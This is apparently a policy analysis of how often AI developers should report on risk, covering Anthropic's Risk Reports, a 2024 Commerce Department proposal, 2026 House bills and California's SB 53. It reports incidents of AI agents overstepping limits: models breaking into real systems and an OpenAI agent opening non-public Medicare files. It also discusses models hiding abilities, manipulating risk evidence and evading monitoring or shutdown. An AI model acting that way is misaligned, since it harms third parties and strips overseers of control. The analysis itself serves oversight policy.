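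The Trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report, although thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time. He initially doubted the value of the series but changed his mind because he found almost all of the 186 pages meaningfully new. This is evidence against the complaint that such reports only repeat system cards, though the company may already know what an outside reader finds new.

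Some of the new material was unflattering. Anthropic had let contractors exchange 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low. Even a check every six months would have fallen within those eleven months at least once. The problem was probably that nobody was checking those conversations, and checking the same things twice as often would not have helped.

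Something similar happened with a set of faulty cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had unintentionally left its models with access to the open internet, and in three incidents they broke into real systems. As thezvi points out, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. One incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. A three-month report might have prompted an earlier search of the records, but only if the report required one.

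### Whether safety staffing is fixed

The diversion claim also depends on companies being unable to find more people for safety work quickly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a statement of August 31, 2026, Anthropic said that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It could therefore add many people to protective work without hiring, by taking them from product work. The share of its employees in security-related jobs was already growing by choice. The company put that share at about 8 percent in 2024 and expected it to rise.

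The transfer does not show that Anthropic could have assigned 150 more people to write Risk Reports. A product engineer can fix access controls or build a system that records what models do, but may need months to learn how to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. The new arrivals can still help indirectly by taking over engineering work from the few people who can make that judgment. Much privacy and reliability work is also unrelated to catastrophic risk.

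Anthropic moved the engineers after serious incidents, when the case for doing so was hard to resist. A reporting deadline might not persuade managers to do the same. The limit on staff for general security work therefore appears to depend partly on the company's priorities, but there may be a real shortage of people who can do specialised risk assessment.

### How much of the writing models can do

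Better models could relieve the specialists by drafting the reports, but there is little public evidence of how far this has gone. Anthropic still assigns the drafting to its experts, although the August report included a review by Claude. According to thezvi, Claude raised a worry he also had about the company's reassurance that its tests had not simply taught the models to pass them. A model can evidently find a weak step in a long safety argument, which reduces the work for colleagues who would otherwise do the first critical reading.

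Models also seem suited to collecting results, checking figures against their sources and noting changes since the previous edition. They are less suited to writing the conclusion about misalignment, because a model would be assessing itself or a closely related model. In version 3.4, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers apply very high standards of evidence if that happens. Automation might therefore save time on writing but increase the time people spend on verification.

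### A simple model of the interval

The calculation below uses invented numbers, not estimates for any company, to show what the choice between three months and six depends on.

Suppose that a report costs C staff-weeks and that the company issues one every T years. It then spends C/T staff-weeks a year on reports. Suppose also that changes relevant to risk happen λ times a year at random moments, and that nobody sees a change until the next report. The average wait is half an interval, T/2. If each year of delay in seeing one change does harm worth d staff-weeks, the delays cost λdT/2 a year. The total yearly cost is

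K(T) = C/T + λdT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + λd/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(λd)).

Let C be 20 staff-weeks and d be 100. With six changes a year, the best interval is √(40/600), or about 0.26 years, which is three months. With 1.5 changes a year, it is √(40/150), or about 0.52 years, a little over six months. Because of the square root, the interval should halve only when changes become four times as frequent. If AI halved the staff time needed for a report, the best interval with 1.5 changes a year would fall from about six months to a little over four.

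The informal guesses from 2024 roughly illustrate how one might estimate λ. If a model passes warning levels at a constant rate, a 30 percent chance in three months corresponds to about 1.4 crossings a year and a best interval of just over six months. Anthropic's teams gave that 30 percent figure for two risks. Counting both, and treating them as independent, doubles the rate and shortens the best interval to about four and a half months, so the answer depends heavily on which changes one counts.

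In this model, an interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total by only 25 percent. A regulator who is unsure whether three months or six is right might therefore do better to improve what the reports cover than to argue over the interval.

The formula leaves out Anthropic's own reason for the longer interval, which was that rushed evaluations are worse. If each round detects a given change with probability p, and a missed change waits for the next round, the average delay becomes T(1/p − 1/2). A six-month evaluation that catches 90 percent of changes then has an average delay of about 3.7 months. For a three-month evaluation, the delay is about 2.3 months if it catches 80 percent and 4.5 months if it catches half. The two schedules are equally fast when the three-month evaluation catches about 58 percent. On speed of detection alone, Anthropic's choice was right only if rushing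 made its tests much worse, though the longer interval also freed staff to improve them. The calculation also assumes that each round offers a fresh chance of detection. If every round uses the same flawed test, a missed change may never be detected.

Other limits are more serious. Nobody has measured d, and converting harm into staff-weeks is partly a moral judgement. An average can mislead, because one change that leads to a catastrophe may matter more than a hundred small ones. A report also helps only if someone acts on it. Change-triggered reports and internal monitoring shorten delays, which weakens the case for frequent periodic reports, but the habit of preparing for the next report may prevent some risky changes.

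The company and the public would also enter different values for d. Anthropic pays the whole cost of a Risk Report, but most of the harm from noticing a risk late could fall on other people. If a company counts only a quarter of the total harm, the formula gives it an interval twice as long as the best one for everyone.

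## The US Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024, a month before Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring AI developers to report to it every three months. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for controlling exports, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The proposal never took effect, but the Bureau estimated how many hours the reports would take. Neither Anthropic nor the companies that later lobbied against the EU's draft Code made such an estimate.

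### What the Bureau proposed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed Commerce to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Bureau drew its authority to demand this information from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require reports in order to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau therefore justified the reports on defence grounds. It wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on these models, whether an adversary could steal or disable them, and whether hostile groups could use them to develop weapons.

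The duty would have applied to any person or company in the United States that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that was acquiring or building a computing cluster with very fast internal networking and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. It would also have applied to those planning to do either within six months. At that speed, a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs take longer because hardware never reaches its theoretical speed, but officials would still have learned from the cluster reports who was able to train such a model, whether or not they had decided to. The Bureau set no revenue threshold, and it believed that at most 15 companies exceeded the technical ones.

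Each company would have emailed a short notification on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing the activities it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to a request for clarification, unless the Bureau agreed to an extension.

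Companies would have answered questions about their training activity and the measures protecting it from attack. They would also have reported who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy) and how they guarded them. They would have reported the results of red-team tests and any safeguards they had added in response. The Bureau was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. A company with no further activities to report would have confirmed this every quarter for seven quarters and then stopped.

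The reports would have been confidential, so companies would not have had to prepare them for publication. The proposal also didn't require any particular test, so a company that tested very little would have had little to report. Violating the rule could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The fine is negligible for anyone who can afford a training run of this size, but the risk of prison might be a stronger deterrent for executives.

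### How many hours the reports would take

The Bureau estimated a burden of 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter. A full-time post at 40 hours a week comes to 2,080 hours a year, so the reports would have taken up 16 percent of one post at each company, or 2.4 posts across all 15.

In its comment, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, interpreted 333 hours as the most the Bureau expected any company to spend. The figure is closer to the minimum, because it is the total of 5,000 hours divided among 15 companies, the most the Bureau thought would qualify. If five companies shared the same total, each would spend 1,000 hours, or nearly half of a full-time job.

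The Bureau gave no cost in dollars and did not explain how it arrived at its estimate of 5,000 hours. It did not divide the hours between engineers and lawyers, so nobody could tell how many would come from safety staff. It also didn't say whether the estimate included time spent on corrections and clarifications, or on any of the testing behind the results. The phrase "new respondents" may exclude companies that had already answered a mandatory survey from the Bureau in January 2024. The estimate covers the companies' time but not the time officials would need to read the answers.

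Still, the estimate would have to be far too low for the reports to take many people away from safety work. If it were ten times too low, each of 15 companies would need 1.6 full-time staff. It would have to be about 19 times too low for each company to need three extra employees, which is Brundage's estimate for the draft EU Code.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act's test

Before a US agency can demand the same information from ten or more people or companies, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires it to justify the demand to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. This is a necessity test, and it works in six steps:

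1. The agency shows that it needs the information to perform one of its functions.
2. It shows that the information has "practical utility", meaning that the agency can actually use it, and can process it in time.
3. It checks that it could not reasonably get the information elsewhere.
4. It estimates the burden on those who must answer, and reduces that burden where practicable.
5. It invites the public to comment on the need, the estimate and ways to lower the burden.
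6. OMB approves or rejects the request. An approval lasts at most three years, after which the agency must make its case again.

An approved request carries a control number, and the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a request that lacks a valid one. OMB's regulations let an agency leave out of its estimate any work that companies would do in the normal course of business, if the agency shows that the work is customary. The distinction between customary work and work added by the request is roughly the same as the one between assessing a risk and documenting it.

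The results of tests for whether a model can help develop biological weapons are a good item on which to try the six steps. The Bureau argued that the government needs these results to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons, and to decide whether to invest in countermeasures. That is a plausible need for an agency that studies the defence industry. The Bureau would have had more trouble justifying questions about a non-military danger, such as poor medical advice from a model.

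Practical utility is harder to show, because someone at the Bureau would have to understand the biology. The commenters also disagreed about how much data would help. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including results that testers had discarded as one-offs. He argued that companies usually report averages, which can hide the rare answer that would help someone cause a catastrophe. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment from a software industry association, warned instead that an overwhelming volume of data could make the information less valuable to the Bureau. Both concerns are reasonable, and Chaudhry's fallback would largely address them. A company that could not share raw data would report the range and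 distribution of its results, so officials could see whether any dangerous answers had occurred and request the details.

This item could have duplicated some test results that developers already published in their system cards, but developers had good reason to leave out the parts that would help an attacker. Another part of Commerce, the US AI Safety Institute, had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models. The Bureau could perhaps have obtained some results for those two companies from the Institute, but not for the rest. Copying existing results into a confidential answer would have taken little work, so the item passes the test when the results are new.

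Asking companies for the same results every quarter would give officials no new information. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised this when it explained the rule, and promised that companies with no changes could send "a simple notification to that effect". But the proposed legal text allowed a short confirmation only from companies with no covered activities. Trade bodies were right to ask what a company had to file for a computing cluster that it had already reported and was still running.

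The Bureau's approach was weakest at the final step. It planned to rely on an existing approval for its surveys of American industry rather than seek a separate one for the AI reports, and it thought the extra 5,000 hours required no change to that approval's burden estimate. Those surveys mostly cover matters like employment, supply chains and finances, which are very different from the results of biological weapons tests. A separate application would have given OMB a better opportunity to ask who was going to interpret the test results.

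Even a strict review under the Act would not have settled whether the reports would take staff from safety work. The Act covers how much time and money a report takes, not what the staff would otherwise have done, so an hour of a lawyer's time counts the same as an hour from one of the few people who can design a test for biological weapons risks.

### What commenters said about frequency and burden

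The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that the Bureau's figure "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. It said quarterly reports would also burden the Bureau, which would have to review a lot of material quickly. SIIA also asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for annual reports.

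All three cited their members' experience or views, but none gave its own figure for the hours involved. This omission is more serious than it was for the companies lobbying in Europe, because some American developers had answered the Bureau's survey on much the same subjects that January and could have counted the hours it took.

The Chamber came closest to describing who would do the work, listing the teams that manage computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support those teams. Safety testers are one of these five groups, so the claim that safety staff would write the reports is only partly true for this rule. SIIA argued that less frequent reports would let companies "focus more on innovating and streamlining operational effectiveness", which is not safety work. It also worried about start-ups,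 although the Bureau expected the rule to cover only well-resourced companies.

Safety groups thought that quarterly reports were too slow on their own. Chaudhry wanted to keep them, add an overview of each company's safety and security practices, and require a separate report within one week whenever a model showed an unexpected dangerous ability. He pointed out that important developments can happen within days. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy likewise recommended, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, that the Bureau be able to request reports outside the quarterly schedule in case of sudden breakthroughs.

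Each notification had to cover six months of plans, but neither side discussed how this affected the choice of interval. A notification on April 15 would have listed everything planned up to October 15, so the July notification would mostly have repeated it. With two notifications a year, the Bureau would still have learned in advance about every training run that a company had planned by the reporting date. It would have missed runs that a company both planned and started between reports, which were the safety groups' concern, but requiring a report whenever plans changed would catch those sooner than quarterly reports would. Annual notifications, which the Chamber preferred, would have left half of each year uncovered unless the Bureau also asked for plans twelve months ahead. The case for reporting twice a year was therefore quite strong, as long as companies also had to report new plans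 promptly.

### What happened to the rule

The Bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect, so nobody could compare the 333 hours with actual filings. California enacted its own quarterly requirement later that year.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect this information, but Commerce still had the power to do so, because the Defense Production Act remained in force and an older executive order had already delegated the power to conduct such surveys to Commerce. The Bureau had surveyed developers in January 2024 without a quarterly rule, so a later administration could survey them again without one.

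### The 2026 House bill

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would also require developers to report to Commerce, but only after an incident. A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of its models had done something reportable, and sooner if the danger was imminent or ongoing.

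Besides accidents, the bill would require developers to report any theft of a model's weights and any model that tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. They would also have to report discovering that a model could substantially help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or, unprompted, AI research, if this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. The bill also covers near misses in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm. It combines incident reports with change-triggered ones, much as Chaudhry had proposed, but drops the periodic report. Commerce would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

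Moran's office argued that the US had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong", in a press release that the Gladewater Mirror reprinted as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. That was true of the federal government, though California already required incident reports. But an official who received only incident reports would not learn about planned training runs, or about the security of a company where nothing had gone wrong yet.

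The amount of work would depend on how often reportable events happen, and it could compete with fixing the problem being reported. In the week after a company discovered that a model had escaped its controls, the people best able to describe the problem would probably be the ones trying to fix it. A company can at least plan around a quarterly deadline. The bill reduces this problem by allowing incomplete first reports and later supplements. It also instructs Commerce to minimise duplication and "undue reporting burden", and the department would presumably have to clear its reporting forms under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

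The penalties are much larger than under the 2024 proposal. Developers could be fined up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. In return, the government could not use what a developer reported to regulate it or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. This should make companies more candid, but a developer could also disclose a serious failure in its safeguards and face no penalty for it unless investigators established the facts independently.

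What developers would have to report depends heavily on an exception for behaviour that appears only because an evaluation set out to provoke it. Developers need some such exception, or every successful red-team test would count as an incident. The exception does not apply if the behaviour suggests that the model would act similarly in ordinary use. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, so it might have argued that the exception applied. It might still have had to report the ability to carry out such an attack as a dangerous capability.

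A bill that Moran introduced in July with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, probably would not have required a report of the break-in. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but it exempts incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outside customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

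The House referred the AI Incident Reporting Act to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). By late August, two Democrats had joined as cosponsors but the House had not voted on the bill, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The same committee is considering the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that would also require developers to publish information about their models and submit to outside review. Its deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine several AI bills for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that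 has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

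## California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

A year after the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, California enacted its own reporting requirement. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

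Staff give unreleased models coding and research tasks, including work on the next generation of models, and sometimes let them run for hours without supervision. If something goes wrong at this stage, people outside the company may never hear of it.

### What the law requires

A summary is due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The developer sends it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The full text of the law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

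A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

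The law has three other reporting duties, which commentators sometimes confuse with the summaries. Some of these duties also apply to smaller frontier developers, which have passed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold.

| Duty | When it is due | Who owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | The Office, in confidence |
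| Review of the safety framework | At least once a year; the developer publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Transparency report | On or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments | The public |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The Office, in confidence; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police |

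Only the summary is likely to give officials regular information about a model that the company has not released.

The summaries may not give the state much information. The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing during a quarter has nothing to summarise, and the law does not make clear whether it must at least confirm this. Each developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. In effect, each developer decides how much testing it must do. It can drop a test it has publicly promised only if it changes the framework and publishes its reasons.

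The law also does not specify a summary's length or contents. It does not define "internal use", so a company might argue that training and testing a model do not count as using it. The Office does not have to approve a company's reporting schedule either. If a company chose to report once a year, someone would have to persuade a court that this was unreasonable.

The Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law does not require them to review the summaries. The law lets the Office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It does not list the summaries among the reports they may pass on, so it is unclear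 whether officials could share a worrying one.

Failing to send a summary also carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that missed all four in a year could owe up to $4 million. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue. A company is not liable for a false statement it made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### How three months entered the bill

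SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the subject, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on their findings.

The bill originally let each developer choose the interval. In July 2025 it would have required developers to publish every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule specified in days, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The version that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined in late August still required publication.

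On September 5, legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries and added the three-month default. In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the switch to confidentiality among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The analysis does not record who proposed three months or why. Perhaps legislators thought a default mattered more once the public could no longer see whether a company kept to its schedule.

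The September change probably reduced the work per report. A company no longer had to prepare a full assessment for publication, which would have meant choosing and justifying each redaction. But it now had to write a summary, possibly more often than it would have chosen.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected in a joint letter. They called the quarterly schedule "unnecessary" and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the Office. They also quoted the expert group's advice that details of specific vulnerabilities should go first to those who can fix them. That is good advice about publication but a weak argument against a confidential filing. The fear of theft is more reasonable, and Brundage had the same worry about the EU's AI Office.

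The trade bodies did not estimate, in their passage on the summaries, how many hours the work would take. The Commerce Department estimated that its broader proposal would take about 83 hours a quarter. A summary of work already done should take less, unless companies write far more than the law requires. A company that finds quarterly summaries too frequent can specify another schedule, although the Attorney General might find that schedule unreasonable.

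The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, came closer to arguing that reporting takes staff from safety work, but it was objecting to the safety protocols in the July bill. In a letter reproduced in the committee's July analysis, it complained that developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". It also said the protocols would take resources from innovation and from releasing useful products, which is a different objection from taking them from safety work. It was especially worried about start-ups, a concern that the $500 million revenue threshold has since mostly resolved.

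The bill's sponsors replied to such complaints that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic made a similar point in a letter supporting the bill, printed in the committee's September analysis, which said SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It also feared that, without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic mentioned the confidential summaries with approval but did not discuss how often they should be due. Its own policy at the time called for evaluations every six months, so some of its quarterly summaries might have contained little new.

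Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee listed by name as a supporter or opponent. Other developers may have preferred to speak through trade bodies, and the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

Opponents also got legislators to drop independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and to cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But legislators removed a provision in the July amendments that would have capped the fine for a harmless and unknowing violation, such as a late report, at $10,000 and let a first offender avoid it by filing within 30 days. The trade bodies had asked for 60 days, arguing that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error would be excessive. Their objection was reasonable, although the severity rule should keep the penalty for a summary filed a week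 late well below the maximum.

Some critics thought the final law was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits it with holding developers to their own commitments but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient".

### The experts' case for purposeful disclosure

In June 2025, the governor's experts argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that disclosure should serve a definite purpose. They also wanted definitions narrow enough to prevent a flood of trivial reports, which would lead the people who send and read them to stop paying attention.

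The experts saw a clear purpose in companies disclosing what they know about their own products. Their main example was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do. They also warned that capable systems might learn to deceive their overseers, so oversight has to cover internal testing as well as finished products. The committee's September analysis used this passage to justify the summaries, since the most serious risks may appear well before release.

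Repetition is a greater danger than the number of summaries. Ten companies filing every quarter would send the Office 40 documents a year, which a small team could read. But if a company copies most of its last summary into the next one, officials may skim it and miss the one paragraph that has changed. A short confirmation that nothing has changed, or a full account of what has, would be quicker to write and easier to use. SB 53 permits this format but doesn't require it.

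Incident reports could multiply much faster, because a company may run thousands of AI agents at once and each can break minor rules. Legislators responded by narrowing the definition of a reportable incident. The July 2025 version included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the final law counts such access only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy the weights of a company's most dangerous model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. The narrower definition prevents an excessive number of reports, but it also excludes a case that officials would want to know about immediately.

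Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 lets any member of the public report an incident. Public reports will rarely help with internal use, since no outside user can notice a problem. Employees are the nearest equivalent. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has violated SB 53, for instance by sending a false summary. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside tester who helped produce the assessment.

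### What a useful summary would contain

SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for companies to answer. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This makes sense, because a released model can be more dangerous inside the company, where it may have access to training systems and model weights. The questions fall into four categories.

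The first is capabilities. A developer would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research and software engineering, and what share of its computing power goes to running them. Regulators could then notice a jump in ability before release. Publishing these details might also reveal a new training run to competitors or lead them to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues would let companies delay publication, give rounded figures or share the details only with regulators. They acknowledge that the tests are difficult to run reliably, but developers already run them for most major releases.

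Questions about usage cover the tasks that models perform, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers help officials estimate how much damage an accident could do. A model that suggests a line of code to an engineer is much less dangerous than one that edits its successor's training data overnight. Answering might give away a company's valuable working methods, though confidentiality can largely prevent this. The answers might also reveal that the company supervises its models poorly. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove this second risk, because poor supervision may concern the regulator too, but officials need the information for that reason.

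To report on safety mitigations, companies would describe how they monitor their models and whether they have tried to defeat that monitoring. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company missed. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But Rein had access to the systems, and he would probably have found less by reading a summary. A detailed description could also help a hacker or a misaligned model avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that training methods that shape a model's behaviour are usually safe to describe, but that details of the specific safeguards meant to catch violations should go only to trusted readers.

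Finally, governance covers which uses the company forbids, who can use its internal models, and what staff do when a model behaves badly. This lets readers check whether the company has prepared for obvious dangers. Anthropic, for instance, tested Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems for 24 hours before giving staff wide access to it. Reporting this information mostly risks the company's reputation, but it could also harm safety. A developer might avoid examining its practices closely if it had to report what it found, or it might cite a rival's weaker rules as a reason not to improve.

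The full list has more than a dozen questions, and Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four that offer large benefits for little effort:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

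A company could answer the first three mainly by updating its previous text. The last requires a new count each time, so it would probably take the most work. It is also the hardest to answer vaguely, and officials could ask about a specific change, such as a fall from 90 percent to 40 percent over two quarters.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report after every significant change in internal use or after 90 days, whichever comes first. A fixed date is useful because companies keep training and modifying internal models, so there is often no natural moment to report. They also warn that frequent changes might lead staff to rush their reports. They adopt a suggestion that a report should be longer the more a model's capabilities or risks have increased. If little had changed in a quarter, the company could mostly reaffirm its earlier argument that the model was safe.

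Charnock and colleagues do not analyse how much staff time this would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure, and they think each later report should take comparatively little. If so, most of the work would be the same whether a company reports once a year or four times. They decline to say whether lawyers, technical staff or a separate team should do the reporting. Under SB 53 as written, a lawyer could draft most of a summary from an existing assessment. Answering the questions in the paper would take more of the specialists' time, so the summaries most useful to officials would also be the most likely to interrupt safety work.

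### The first year

A developer that counted its quarters from January 1, 2026 would have had to submit three summaries by the end of September. The public can find out little about what they contained or whether they helped. From January 2027 the Office must produce an annual report, but it need only cover critical safety incidents. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not appear in it, because California officials thought it fell below the reporting threshold.

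The usefulness of the summaries therefore depends heavily on the officials who receive them. SB 53 does not say how many people should read them or what technical training those people need. The Office has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford. Two others involved in that paper are now at developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the governor's expert group, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the paper, is at OpenAI. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the state is competing with the companies it regulates for the same experts. If the Office has few experts, repetitive summaries will waste their time as well as the companies'.

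Ziosi and colleagues advise California to be especially careful with its early decisions, including which companies the law covers, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also urge California to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The risk from such automation would develop mainly through internal use, so the summaries could provide some of the earliest evidence of it.

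The "verify" part of their approach is harder to find in the law. Ziosi and colleagues describe a system in which government bodies can check companies' claims about their risks, but SB 53 does not expressly let the Office inspect a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. Legislators also removed the audits that might have provided this check, though Illinois has since required annual audits. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their published frameworks create a record that others can later use against them. This seems optimistic, because an official without access to the models cannot tell whether a reassuring summary is true.

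Voluntary access for outside evaluators could fill part of the gap. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first assessment of risk from internal use across several companies. If the Office could compare a company's summary with METR's findings on the same models, it could better judge how far to trust the company's next summary.

The Office could also ask companies how long each summary took and who wrote it, though unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no express power to demand an answer. It could still keep its own record of which summaries led to a question or a change in safeguards.

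### Would a summary have revealed the Medicare incident?

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government 84 days after the incident, on September 10.

OpenAI took longer to discover the incident than to report it to the government. Depending on when in August the company found out, discovery took between 44 and 74 days, and reporting took another 10 to 40.

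A quarterly summary would probably not have helped. If OpenAI's summaries covered calendar quarters, one would have been due around June 30, before the company knew about the incident, and the next around September 30, after Australia had been told. A different schedule might by chance have put a deadline between the discovery and September 10. Even then, the summary would have gone to California in confidence, and the law does not expressly allow the Office to share it, least of all with a foreign government.

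The incident might not have belonged in a summary anyway. Opening health files is a serious breach of privacy, but it is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A careful company might still have mentioned the incident as a sign that its agents could exceed their authority in more dangerous ways. The company could also have left it out, arguing that it had not assessed catastrophic risk from the event, or that the agent was being trained or tested and was not in "internal use".

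An incident report would have been more direct, but SB 53 probably did not require one. Nobody stole model weights, and there is no sign that anyone was injured. The event would otherwise have been reportable only if the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Opening a file without permission would not be enough. The broader July 2025 definition would not clearly have covered the case either. If the event had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to file a report, so the deadline would have fallen before September 10 only if OpenAI had discovered it before August 26.

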